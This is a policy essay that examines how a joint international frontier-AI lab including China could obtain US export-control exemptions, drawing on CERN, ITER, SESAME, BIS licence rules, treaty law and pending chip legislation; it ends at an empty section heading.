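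A scientist's employer determined whether they could stay at CERN. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 people stayed by finding posts with institutes in Europe or the United States. Others lost their connection to CERN, and with it their Swiss or French visas. CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, and equipment worth 50 million francs that Russia was due to supply. The joint lab could lose its Chinese secondees just as abruptly, and employing people directly would protect more of them.

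A government can easily let an agreement lapse when the other side has no vote. ITER's agreement, by contrast, has no procedure for expelling a member, and members other than the host could not withdraw until it had been in force for ten years. The joint lab's founders will have to decide how easily members can leave or be removed. China may not join if the other members can remove it, but if they can't, the US government will be slower to license anything it could not later get back.

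International status did make a difference for the one Russian link that survived. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, near Moscow, is an intergovernmental organisation with 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN, which was still active in December 2024. CERN restricted the link to existing projects and people. Critics replied that the institute was international mostly in name. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, pointed out that nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its staff were Russian. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) recounts that Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's representative on the CERN Council, called the link a back door for Russian spies.

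An American official reading the joint lab's accounts would also work out China's share. China would have a quarter of the ownership and a fifth of the staff, making it far less dominant than Russia is at the institute. That should help the lab argue that it is not a Chinese entity, but its treaty status would be a weaker defence if China's share grew.

### SESAME and the payment Iran could not make

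SESAME, in Jordan, has the most mutually hostile members of all. It runs a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense light for studying materials. When it opened in May 2017, its members were Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey, according to Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific beacon in the Middle East* (2017).

The controls that affected SESAME were financial. PBS's *New Middle Eastern Particle Accelerator's Motto is "Science for Peace"* reports that Iran was one of several members that promised $5 million each towards a new main ring, but that sanctions blocked its payment. SESAME had been an intergovernmental organisation since 2004, but this did not help because the payment had to go through banks, which had to obey the sanctions. Iran remained a member, and the other members found money elsewhere.

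SESAME's synchrotron was easier to supply than a frontier AI cluster would be. Germany donated parts of BESSY I, a synchrotron it no longer needed, and they now feed electrons into SESAME's main ring. CERN helped design and test the ring's magnets, and companies in Cyprus, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom received contracts for further work, according to CORDIS's *A boost for SESAME in the Middle East*. Second-hand equipment was good enough for useful science at SESAME, but a frontier AI lab limited to equipment that nobody minded Iran or China having would soon fall behind the frontier.

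Iran's missing $5 million is the more useful precedent for a planner. If Washington imposed sanctions on the Chinese ministry that paid China's share, the treaty might protect money already in the lab's account. But the lab's bank in Zurich would probably refuse the next transfer if it needed access to dollars.

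## The legal routes to an exemption

Treaty status alone would not get the joint lab its chips, so the governments whose export controls block the sales would have to relax those controls. The US controls matter most because they cover nearly every chip the lab could buy. US officials have five ways to relax them, and the easiest to grant are also the easiest to revoke. The times in the table are rough estimates.

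| Route | Who grants it | What it could cover | Time needed | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licences | Commerce, after consulting other departments | Named items for named recipients | Months per application | Commerce |
| License Exception GOV, paragraph (b) | The US agency that runs the programme | Items in the agency's contract or written authorisation | Weeks, once the programme exists | The agency or BIS |
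| New BIS exception or exclusion | BIS, with White House support | Most things under the EAR | Months to draft, days to take effect | BIS, by another rule |
| Statute | Congress and the President | The EAR, arms rules and sanctions together | A year or more | Congress |
| Treaty | The President and two-thirds of the Senate, usually with a statute as well | Whatever the members agree | Several years | Congress, within US law; any member that withdraws |

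### Individual licences

Suppliers can apply for licences under existing law. BIS consults the Defense, Energy and State Departments, and its regulations give them 90 days to decide an application or refer a dispute to the President. A licence normally lasts four years and covers one supplier's shipments. If the example lab needed licences for six suppliers and replaced its equipment every two years, it might need a dozen licences over four years.

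Under the Export Control Reform Act, Commerce may attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. Broader permissions are not much safer. For years, the South Korean chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix brought American equipment into their Chinese factories without individual licences, but in August 2025 BIS announced that this permission would end in about four months.

### The exception for US government programmes

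Under paragraph (b) of License Exception GOV, the lab's suppliers might not need to apply for a licence. The paragraph covers US government programmes with foreign governments or international organisations, provided they are "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". A lab that Congress had approved would easily meet the first condition. If the President had joined on his own authority, the Energy Department would need to find an existing statute that allowed it to take part.

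The June 2026 text in the eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* offers several ways to use the paragraph:

- A US agency may send items to itself for the programme. The Energy Department could buy 12,500 chips, a quarter of the example lab's total, and keep them in Zurich as its own equipment.
- A company may send items for a cooperative programme if the agreement is in force, the company has a contract with the US agency, and the head of that agency or a delegate has authorised it in writing. The authorisation must list the items, the recipients and any limits on sharing technology with foreigners.
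- A company may send "microelectronics items" if its contract with a US agency provides for the export.
- Exporters may send items at the written request or direction of the Defense or Energy Department.

The last of these is short, and on a literal reading, one letter from the Energy Department could release all 50,000 chips. BIS would probably reject that reading because it would make the careful conditions for cooperative programmes pointless. The lab's lawyers should still ask about it early, since a favourable answer would save them a lot of work.

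The choice of recipient is also a problem. Under paragraph (b), international organisations to which the United States belongs are not US agencies, and the only shipments allowed to them are the personal goods of American representatives. This is hard to reconcile with the provisions on programmes with international organisations. It would be safest for the Energy Department to own the chips and let the lab use them, but one member would then control hardware that all four relied on. If the department later gave the chips to the lab, it might need separate permission.

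This route could even cover exports to China. The eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lists the few exceptions that exporters may use for advanced AI chips going to D:5 countries or to companies headquartered there, and GOV paragraph (b) is among them. This is the July 2026 text, and BIS amended the same part of the regulations in November. A supplier would therefore have to confirm that the option is still available and that the new data-centre control allows it, since some end-use controls accept few exceptions or none.

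BIS may withdraw any licence exception without notice. If the chips were already on a ship, it could order the crew to unload them at the next port or bring them back.

### What a President can do alone

A President could get the lab its own exception without Congress. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department create exceptions "as warranted" to further the act's objectives. Supporters of the lab would cite the objective of keeping the United States ahead in science and technology, while opponents would cite that of protecting U.S. technology from countries that may threaten the nation's security. Courts would rarely have to settle the dispute, because Congress exempted decisions under the act from most of the usual judicial review. For the same reason, the lab would find it hard to sue if a later President cancelled the exception.

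The act requires the government to notify Congress 30 days before it licenses certain exports to countries that the Secretary of State has found to support terrorism repeatedly. China is not one of those countries, so this requirement would not apply to exports there.

However, the U.S. Code also requires the President to impose controls whatever the nature of the transaction, and it specifically mentions joint ventures and joint development agreements. BIS therefore could not simply declare that export controls do not apply to collaborative projects. It would have to use its power to make exceptions and explain how an exemption for the laboratory served the act's objectives.

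Some work would remain off limits because the act itself restricts Americans' support for missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Commerce must refuse a licence if the activity would make a material contribution to such a weapon. The act also requires the President to coordinate its controls with the arms rules and sanctions, but it does not replace either. An exception from the EAR would therefore leave the ITAR and the Tiananmen sanctions in force.

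BIS can act quickly once the White House has decided. Its November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. The rule removed several licence exceptions, and Morrison Foerster note that shipments already in transit got a conditional 30-day grace period. A new President could have the lab's exception removed just as quickly.

China has benefited from this speed too. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the bureau's rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies about six weeks after its introduction, as part of a trade truce with Beijing and without a vote in Congress. But the relief was granted for only one year, which gave Washington something to bargain with when it expired. The lab would not want its chip supply to depend on the renewal of a temporary suspension.

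### The standards rule as a precedent

BIS has already made a lasting exemption for work on technical standards alongside blacklisted Chinese companies. These standards are the shared specifications that let one company's phone connect to another's network. Engineers from competing companies write them together, and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, takes part in much of this work.

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Within a week it had to issue a temporary licence so that American companies could keep working on 5G standards in the same groups as Huawei. The permanent solution took five more years:

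1. In June 2020, as the temporary licence was about to expire, BIS let companies release some low-level technology and software to Huawei for standards work. Companies complained that the definitions were so unclear that they were still staying away.
2. In September 2022 it extended the permission to many other companies on the Entity List. But it had listed over 400 organisations under provisions that the permission did not mention, so engineers still had to work out which rule applied to whom.
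3. In July 2024 it took qualifying standards work out of the EAR altogether.

BIS (2024) explained the final step in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*. It judged that losing American influence over standards would endanger national security far more than releasing low-level technology. Other countries were ready to write the standards themselves, and American companies would then have to build products to meet those standards.

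In the 2024 rule, BIS moved from an exception to an exclusion because companies did not trust the narrower exception. An item under an exception is still subject to the EAR, so lawyers must keep checking every other control. An exclusion is more useful because it removes the item from the EAR for that activity, so the end-use and end-user controls no longer apply.

The example lab could use the rule now. Suppose its American staff and a Chinese institute on the Entity List wanted to write a standard test for whether AI models can break into computer networks. They could share code classified as EAR99 or subject to the lightest controls on the Commerce list, provided they intended to publish the standard. Certain cryptographic software and technology also qualifies. Restricted AI chip designs do not, and neither would work on a model the lab planned to keep secret.

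It would be much harder to get a similar exclusion for the whole lab. Standards work was going ahead with or without American companies, so the US government lost influence by keeping them out, whereas a frontier lab might never open without American chips. The standards rule also covers only modest technology that ends up in public documents, while the lab would use advanced chips and keep some results secret.

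The argument for an exemption is stronger for safety research. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that blacklisted companies might keep security flaws they discover to themselves if others shut them out. AI safety work has the same problem, because a Chinese lab that finds a dangerous flaw in a widely used training method may be the only one that knows. BIS could define "safety-related activity" much as it defined standards-related activity, and cover tests and repairs that the joint lab intends to publish. That would leave out the most sensitive findings, but it would be a far easier request than an exemption for every chip.

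### What Congress could add

A statute could do three things that BIS cannot. It could exempt the lab from the EAR, the arms rules and sanctions in one act. It could authorise American membership expressly, which would settle the first half of the test under GOV. And it could stop a later President from withdrawing the exemption by regulation.

Congress rarely gives up that much control. A more typical model is the No Technology for Terror Act, a 2024 law on exports of certain technology to Iran. It lets the Commerce Secretary waive its requirements in the national interest after reporting to four congressional committees, and the authority it grants expires after seven years. A similar statute for the lab might exempt chips for Zurich but let the President suspend the exemption if China used them for military work.

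Seven years would be a reasonable term for a lab that replaces its chips every year or two, but too short for members paying for buildings and power supplies. Those members would want the statute to keep existing licences valid after the exemption expired, so that a missed vote did not leave running equipment unlicensed.

### How a treaty would work in American law

Between governments, a treaty is the most secure route, but its effect inside the United States depends on how the negotiators and the Senate word it.

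A treaty that is not self-executing binds the United States internationally but has no force in domestic law until Congress passes legislation to implement it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the ruling was not enforceable in American courts and that the President could not make it so on his own.

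The President could sign a lab treaty that was not self-executing and have BIS carry it out by regulation, because he already has the power to write exceptions to the EAR. For any restriction in a statute, he would need a waiver that Congress had already provided, or a new law.

Even a self-executing treaty would not protect the lab from Congress. American courts give treaties and federal statutes equal rank, so the later one prevails if they conflict. The Supreme Court applied this rule to Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer who had lived in San Francisco for 12 years. He left to visit China in 1887 with a certificate that entitled him to return, but Congress cancelled all such certificates a week before his ship arrived back in October 1888. The court accepted that the new law broke American treaties with China and upheld it anyway. A future Congress could ban chip exports to the lab in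 the same way.

The President might prefer an executive agreement, like the one for the space station. If Congress has authorised the agreement or approves it afterwards, it can have much the same force as a statute. Without that support, it cannot override a statute. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an agreement in which Canada had promised to control its potato exports to the United States, because the President had bypassed the procedure Congress had set for limiting farm imports. The Supreme Court later upheld the result on other grounds. An agreement on chips would be safer if it stayed within what the Export Control Reform Act allows.

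Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not cite its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Of the lab's four members, only China and Japan are parties to the convention, but governments widely accept the rule as binding on all states. If Congress banned the exports, a Californian supplier would have to obey the ban, and the United States would be in breach of its obligations to the other three members.

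The members would then need somewhere to bring a claim. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the founding agreement would need its own arbitration clause. Arbitrators could order compensation but could not make a supplier ship anything. The members should therefore agree in advance how to value a missing delivery, for example at the cost of renting equivalent computing until the chips arrive.

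### What Britain and Australia obtained

The United States has used treaties to relax its arms-export rules for close allies. President Bush had failed to persuade Congress to exempt Britain and Australia by statute, so in 2007 he signed a defence-trade treaty with each.

| Step | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 21 and 26 June 2007 | 5 September 2007 |
| Senate consent | 29 September 2010 | 29 September 2010 |
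| US implementing law | 8 October 2010 | 8 October 2010 |
| Entry into force | 13 April 2012 | 16 May 2013 |

The British treaty took almost five years and the Australian one more than five and a half, partly because of the question of whether they were self-executing. The preambles described the treaties as self-executing in the United States, which would have let the President put them into effect without the House of Representatives. The Senate consented only after declaring that they were not, and Congress then passed a law to implement them. The lab's negotiators therefore could not settle the matter just by writing "self-executing" into their text.

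The treaties allowed trade without licences only among approved government sites and companies, and only for agreed purposes such as joint operations and shared research. They excluded a long list of items, including stealth technology, many missile parts and systems that recognise targets for groups of unmanned vehicles. By most accounts, companies made little use of the arrangement, partly because ordinary licences were more familiar.

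The three governments tried again after announcing their AUKUS security partnership in September 2021. Congress had to act first because, as the State Department explains, the law had restricted the department's power to exempt Britain and Australia. In December 2023 Congress told the department to exempt the two countries if their export controls were comparable to the American ones. The exemption, under section 38(l) of the Arms Export Control Act, took effect on 1 September 2024.

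The new exemption is broader but still has a list of excluded technologies, which covers certain missile items, protections against tampering and some classified intelligence equipment. Both parties to a transfer must be authorised users. The activity must take place within the three countries, so several commenters objected that the exemption could not support British or Australian forces deployed elsewhere. Rules on registration, record-keeping and penalties still apply.

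China would not necessarily need longer than Britain and Australia did. They wanted relief from the arms rules for their whole defence trade, which required legislation. The lab would mostly need relief from the EAR for one site, and BIS could write that in months. An argument between the President and Congress about their own powers, which had little to do with how far Washington trusted London, also caused much of the delay before 2012.

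The conditions are a better guide than the timetable to what China could expect. Close allies had to accept approved users, excluded items and territorial limits, so China should expect terms at least as strict. A similar exemption might cover the Zurich site and a list of vetted staff, but not an American engineer working in Beijing for a month. The requirement for comparable export controls, which Australia changed its law to meet, would be the hardest for China to satisfy. China has extensive controls, but it uses some of them to resist American ones, and Congress would be unlikely to accept them as equivalent.

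### Three ways to write the clause

The founding agreement has to set out what happens when a member's export law interferes with the laboratory's work. The three short drafts below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

> National law prevails: Each Member shall provide the items that the Laboratory needs, to the extent that the Member's export-control laws allow.

> Each Member shall decide within 30 days on any application to send the Laboratory an item listed in the Annex. The Member shall approve the application unless it gives the Council written reasons for refusing.

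One route is for the treaty to override national law, with a clause such as "No Member shall require a licence for sending a listed item to the Laboratory or sharing it with the Laboratory's staff, and this Agreement prevails over any national law to the contrary."

Suppose the lab orders 10,000 new chips and the United States refuses to license them. If national law prevails under the lab's agreement, the United States has broken no promise and owes nothing. Article 19 of the space station agreement and the ITER agreement provide roughly this, and governments readily sign such terms because they give up so little.

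Under a license-or-explain clause, a member could lawfully refuse a license only if it gave reasons. American officials could probably always find some, so the clause would not guarantee the laboratory any chips. It would still change how the licensing office behaved, because an application could not sit unanswered for a year, and a member that refused for commercial advantage would have to give its partners an invented security reason. Officials may have real reasons that they cannot tell China, such as intelligence about a particular institute. The agreement could let them give the Council a short public reason and give the details to a neutral expert whom all the members had accepted.

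Under the override clause, the United States would be in breach as soon as it refused an export, but the supplier still could not legally ship unless American law already contained the exemption. The members should therefore agree that the clause takes effect only after each has changed its law. The clause would also require China to release the supercomputing know-how in its catalogue of restricted technologies, which Beijing might find as hard to accept as Washington would find releasing the chips.

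All the stronger drafts depend on the annex, which would go out of date quickly if it named particular chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy for China has this weakness, because it covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when the bureau published it. The members could instead use a rolling definition, such as any chip that American customers have been able to buy for 12 months. The lab would always be about a year behind the newest hardware, a serious disadvantage in frontier research, but it would not have to renegotiate the annex for each new generation of chips.

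"License or explain" is probably the best of the three for this lab. BIS could support it with a regulation that gave listed items for Zurich a presumption of approval. The United States would keep its power to refuse, and suppliers could rely on an American rule as well as a diplomatic promise.

### A draft treaty that presumes approval

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a published draft treaty, already includes a presumption of this kind. It proposes a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building AI smarter than humans with current methods would probably cause human extinction.

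Article VI of the draft forbids members to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them unless an international technical body authorises and tracks the sale. It sets a different starting point for each kind of sale:

| Sale | Starting point |
|---|---|
| AI chips, within or between member states | Presumption of approval |
| Chip-making equipment, within or between member states | No presumption; the Executive Council must agree by consensus |
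| Either, to anyone outside the member states | Presumption of denial |

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, so each could block a sale of equipment to the other. The drafters' notes on the website If Anyone Builds It explain that chips and equipment are treated differently because of how long they last. AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that had bought a whole supply chain could leave the treaty and keep making chips. The notes also describe access to chips as a reason to join.

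This goes further than any of the three clauses, because an international body would make decisions that BIS now makes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a similar arrangement, in which members share a list of restricted countries and exporters in effect need a licence from an international authority. It warns that such an agreement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it.

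The joint lab could not adopt the draft unchanged as its founding agreement. The draft bans training runs above about 10²⁴ operations, which the example lab's chips would reach in about 14 hours. The frontier model the lab could train in two months would take a hundred times that many operations. Scher and colleagues can presume approval because inspectors would watch the chips and prevent the kind of work the lab exists to do.

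The draft treaty's geographic coverage would also cause problems. If Switzerland stayed out, sales to the Zurich site would start with a presumption of denial, while sales to the American, Chinese, French and Japanese sites would not. Article VI makes no special provision for Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. China would object to Taiwan joining as a state. But if Taiwan did not count as part of a member state, new equipment for those factories would also face a presumption of denial, which would eventually reduce everyone's supply of chips.

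The lab can still borrow the underlying bargain. Its members could presume approval for chips that stay at a declared site under joint inspection, and leave chip-making equipment out of the agreement. The lab does not need to make its own chips, so excluding the equipment would do little harm to its work and would remove the transfer that Washington fears most.

### What an export exemption leaves in place

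Even a complete exemption from the EAR and ITAR would leave several other American rules in force. The members could deal with those rules in the same statute, but they would have to list them explicitly.

Sanctions come first because they can stop payments as well as goods. The Treasury could still forbid Americans to deal with a Chinese institute it had blacklisted, even if the institute were a full participant in the lab. In December 2022 the Treasury added standing permissions to many of its sanctions programmes for the official business of certain international organisations, including the United Nations. The members should ask the Treasury to extend these permissions to the lab, although a permission for the lab's own business might not cover everything a Chinese participant wanted to do.

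Outbound-investment rules could keep out private American partners. Since January 2025 the Treasury has restricted American investment in certain Chinese technology. In their original form, the rules forbid Americans to enter a joint venture with a Chinese partner, anywhere in the world, if they know the venture will develop an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The example lab's model would use ten times that. A Californian cloud company that took a stake in the lab alongside a Chinese state company could therefore break the rules even if it had a licence for every chip. The Treasury Secretary can exempt a transaction in the national interest.

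Training data has its own restrictions. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has limited transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and five other countries, and to people and companies with certain ties to them. The limits apply to health records from more than 10,000 people and genomes from more than 100. If an American hospital gave the lab 50,000 patient records to train a medical model, the hospital would have to make sure that no Chinese institute could access them, even if they were anonymised. The rule exempts official US government business and transfers that some international agreements require, so careful wording in the founding agreement could help the lab qualify for an exemption.

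The Energy Department would still control help with foreign nuclear technology, and classified information would stay classified. If the lab bought an American start-up, the U.S. government could review the purchase because of China's share in the lab. China's own export laws would also apply until Beijing relaxed them. Chinese staff would still need visas to visit a site in Virginia.

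## Whether governments would grant and keep an exemption

Every American route to an exemption depends on someone in Washington wanting a lab with China as a member, and in December 2026 few people there do. Most published plans for an international lab leave China out or give it a minor role, and Congress is close to passing tighter chip controls. China has also bought few of the chips that the United States is already willing to license.

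### What the published plans say about China

The most detailed plan is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). It models the project on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments shared communications satellites from 1964. The project would aim to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

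Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join only later, by buying a share. The same is true of France, which is a full member of the example lab.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and newcomers could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If China bought all 23 per cent, it would have about 24 per cent of the votes, close to its quarter of the example lab, but very little power. The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, and the founders' 67 per cent would be just enough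 to pass them without China.

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He also leaves Taiwan out, to make China more likely to join. His draft treaty lets member countries buy frontier chips, so admitting China would mean relaxing the US chip rules for the main country those rules target.

An AI lab could start with allies and admit China later, as Intelsat did in 1977, 13 years after it began. But the lab would then lose any benefit it had under License Exception GOV.

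In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) rejects Chinese membership, calling a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable". He argues that CERN, ITER and the space station could include rivals because they were mainly scientific, while frontier AI has much greater military value and a very high risk of espionage and model theft. He prefers to copy the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get different levels of access while the United States leads.

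The space station fits this argument less well than CERN does, since the Russian companies with the most to gain from the station also made missile parts. Belfield's argument about feasibility is stronger. He ranks a US-led allied project as less feasible than a private or national one, and a lab with China would be harder still.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. The plan could hardly succeed without China, which could otherwise ignore the ban and overtake the countries that obeyed it.

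The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues gives China an equal place, but in a body that would ban frontier training rather than carry it out.

### Arguments for a Chinese seat

The main argument for including China is that it might slow a dangerous race. If each government fears that the other is about to pull ahead, both have a reason to skip safety tests. Forethought lists racing or conflict with an excluded China as a disadvantage of MacAskill's plan compared with a project led by the United Nations.

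But a shared lab would slow the race only if it replaced some of its members' domestic work. Under MacAskill's proposal, members would need permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project. The example lab has no such rule. The United States and China could both join it, learn what they could and keep racing, which would leave the world with one more frontier developer. The argument therefore supports a limit on national training runs more than it supports a shared lab.

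A seat would also let each side see what the other was doing. Belfield points out that the members of a joint project have to tell one another when a training run will start, how long it will last and how much computing it will use. He suggests passing some of this information to rivals, along with edited safety results. Chinese staff inside the lab would learn more than they could from an edited report and would be harder to deceive.

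They would still see only the lab's own work. A government with a secret project would run it somewhere else, so inspections outside the lab would still be necessary. Inspectors can visit a data centre whether or not its owner belongs to a lab, which weakens this argument too.

The third argument is legitimacy. China has about a sixth of the world's people, and decisions about very powerful AI would affect all of them. MacAskill admits that his founding group is unrepresentative and unfair to most of humanity, but he prefers democracies because he thinks they are more likely to reflect on moral questions and compromise, and because a coalition of them is less likely to become authoritarian. A lab with China would represent more people, but it would still exclude India, Africa and Latin America.

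### Arguments against it

Opponents worry first about leaks. Belfield notes that the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs, had British citizenship, so excluding a rival does not stop it from spying. He also wrote in 2024 that no AI company had security good enough to reliably stop criminal gangs or insiders, let alone a capable state. If China could steal a model anyway, the United States would lose less by giving it a seat.

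This reply works only if the lab does not give its weights to the members. In the example lab, all four members might receive the shared model, and in that case China would not need to steal it. The United States would be giving China a frontier model funded partly with American money, along with what Chinese engineers had learned while building it.

Military use is a harder objection to answer. The members could promise to use the lab's models only for peaceful purposes, as ITER's members do with its technology. But an inspector can count the parts of a reactor, while nobody in Zurich could tell whether an army unit in Beijing or Washington was running a copy of the model.

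The United States would also give up some bargaining power. Belfield argues that governments that control the chip supply can use that control later to obtain other things, such as safety rules. Once China had a guaranteed supply through the lab, Washington could no longer offer chips in return for inspections.

Supporters could reply that this power shrinks as China learns to make better chips, so the United States should use it to negotiate a deal soon. That is a reasonable argument, but the deal need not include a share in a frontier lab. On balance, the case for letting China see and test the lab's work is much stronger than the case for giving it the weights.

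### Washington

BIS loosened its controls on chips for China in January 2026 by relaxing its policy on H200s, then tightened them in November through its rules on foreign data centres. If a lab took three years to build, the controls could change like this several times before it trained a model.

The November rule came amid spy allegations involving Nvidia. Lawmakers and advocates said the allegations made chip legislation more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

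Three bills are now close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and the full text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

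| Bill | What it would do | Effect on the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | None on H100s; could block an upgrade in Shanghai, or in Zurich if the lab counts as Chinese |
| Chip Security Act | Require security features that show whether exported chips have been diverted | Would affect new chips for any site outside the United States |
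| Match Act | Restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment | Little direct effect, since the lab makes no chips |

The AI Overwatch Act matters most for an exemption, because it would put a ban into statute. If the act applied to the lab, even a President who supported the lab might need a new law to supply it with Blackwell chips. The members should check whether the final text has a national-interest waiver and how it defines a Chinese buyer.

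The Chip Security Act might even help. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a way of checking that exported chips had not gone to a forbidden destination. This could mean location signals or periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, fairly objects that inspections on a known timetable give smugglers time to move the chips.

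Location signals could give the lab a cheap way to address one American worry, by showing that all 50,000 chips were still in Zurich. The signals would not show who was using the chips. A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, is aimed at that problem and would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips much as it controls shipments. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it is not one of the three in the defence package.

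Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports two forecasts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected President Trump to sign a defence bill that contained them, because Trump wants the military spending. Since all the necessary committee leaders now seem to agree, Steinhauser's figure may be too low.

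Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. This probably won't help the lab much, because politicians in both parties support chip controls. A Democratic Congress may take more interest in international AI safety, but it would be reluctant to give President Trump broad freedom to decide what China receives.

The President is more flexible. In an interview in Shenzhen, he said he might let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer processors had replaced them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026). His term ends in January 2029, so he could approve the sales in two years but not in three. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saw no need for more limits on older Nvidia chips.

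None of this shows support for sharing a frontier lab. After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said that American AI companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An administration with this view might sell China older chips, but would see little reason to help it train a new frontier model.

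### Two older limits on work with China

Congress repeatedly let NASA pay Russia for seats to the space station, but since 2011 it has forbidden NASA to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. This rule is known as the Wolf Amendment, after Frank Wolf, the Virginia congressman behind it. Wolf retired in 2015, but Congress has kept renewing the rule in its annual spending laws.

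The ban does not apply if another law allows the work, or if NASA certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that a project carries no risk of passing sensitive technology to China and involves no officials responsible for human-rights abuses. In 2023 NASA used a certification to let American researchers apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back. Rock samples carry little risk of this kind, but no official could honestly make the same certification for a shared frontier model.

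The Wolf Amendment does not cover the Energy Department, which would be the more likely American partner in a joint lab. It also applies only to bilateral work. A lab that included France and Japan might fall outside a similar rule, although cautious officials might read the rule more broadly. In 2013 NASA staff turned Chinese scientists away from a conference in California, and Wolf had to explain that his amendment did not cover multilateral meetings. NASA then reversed the decision.

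The science agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979 is more directly relevant. For decades the United States and China renewed it about every five years with little argument. After 2018 American critics complained that China gained more from it and might use joint research for its armed forces. The Biden administration extended it twice, by six months each time, let it lapse in August 2024 and signed a narrower version that December.

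The new version runs for five years and covers only basic research between government bodies. The State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI and advanced chips. American officials therefore kept the agreement with China but removed the joint lab's entire field from it. The agreement is due for renewal in 2029, and any change to that exclusion would be an early sign that American officials were reconsidering.

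### Beijing

China's government has its own reasons to hesitate. It wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and it discouraged purchases of American ones even before the H200 became available. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own supply, and that China was probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, also found in September that the licensed chips were not selling.

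Chinese companies may still lack enough computing power despite weak orders. Some of them rent advanced American chips in other countries, which is why BIS wrote the November rule. So a joint lab might attract Beijing as a source of the best hardware. But the Chinese government would not want its AI industry to depend on machines that Washington could cut off, and it would probably keep funding its own chips whatever the lab offered.

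Beijing also opposes the American bills and has denounced the plan to put them in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could hardly join a lab that formally accepted those controls without seeming to give way. A clause letting national law prevail would therefore be harder for China to sign than it was at ITER, where the controls affected less important technology.

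China wants international cooperation on AI, but on its own terms. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. His proposal covered shared rules and help for developing countries, but not a jointly owned frontier lab. A government that offers to host a world organisation is unlikely to settle for a minority share in an American-led lab, so Beijing would probably reject MacAskill's terms even if Washington accepted them.

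### What the two presidents have agreed

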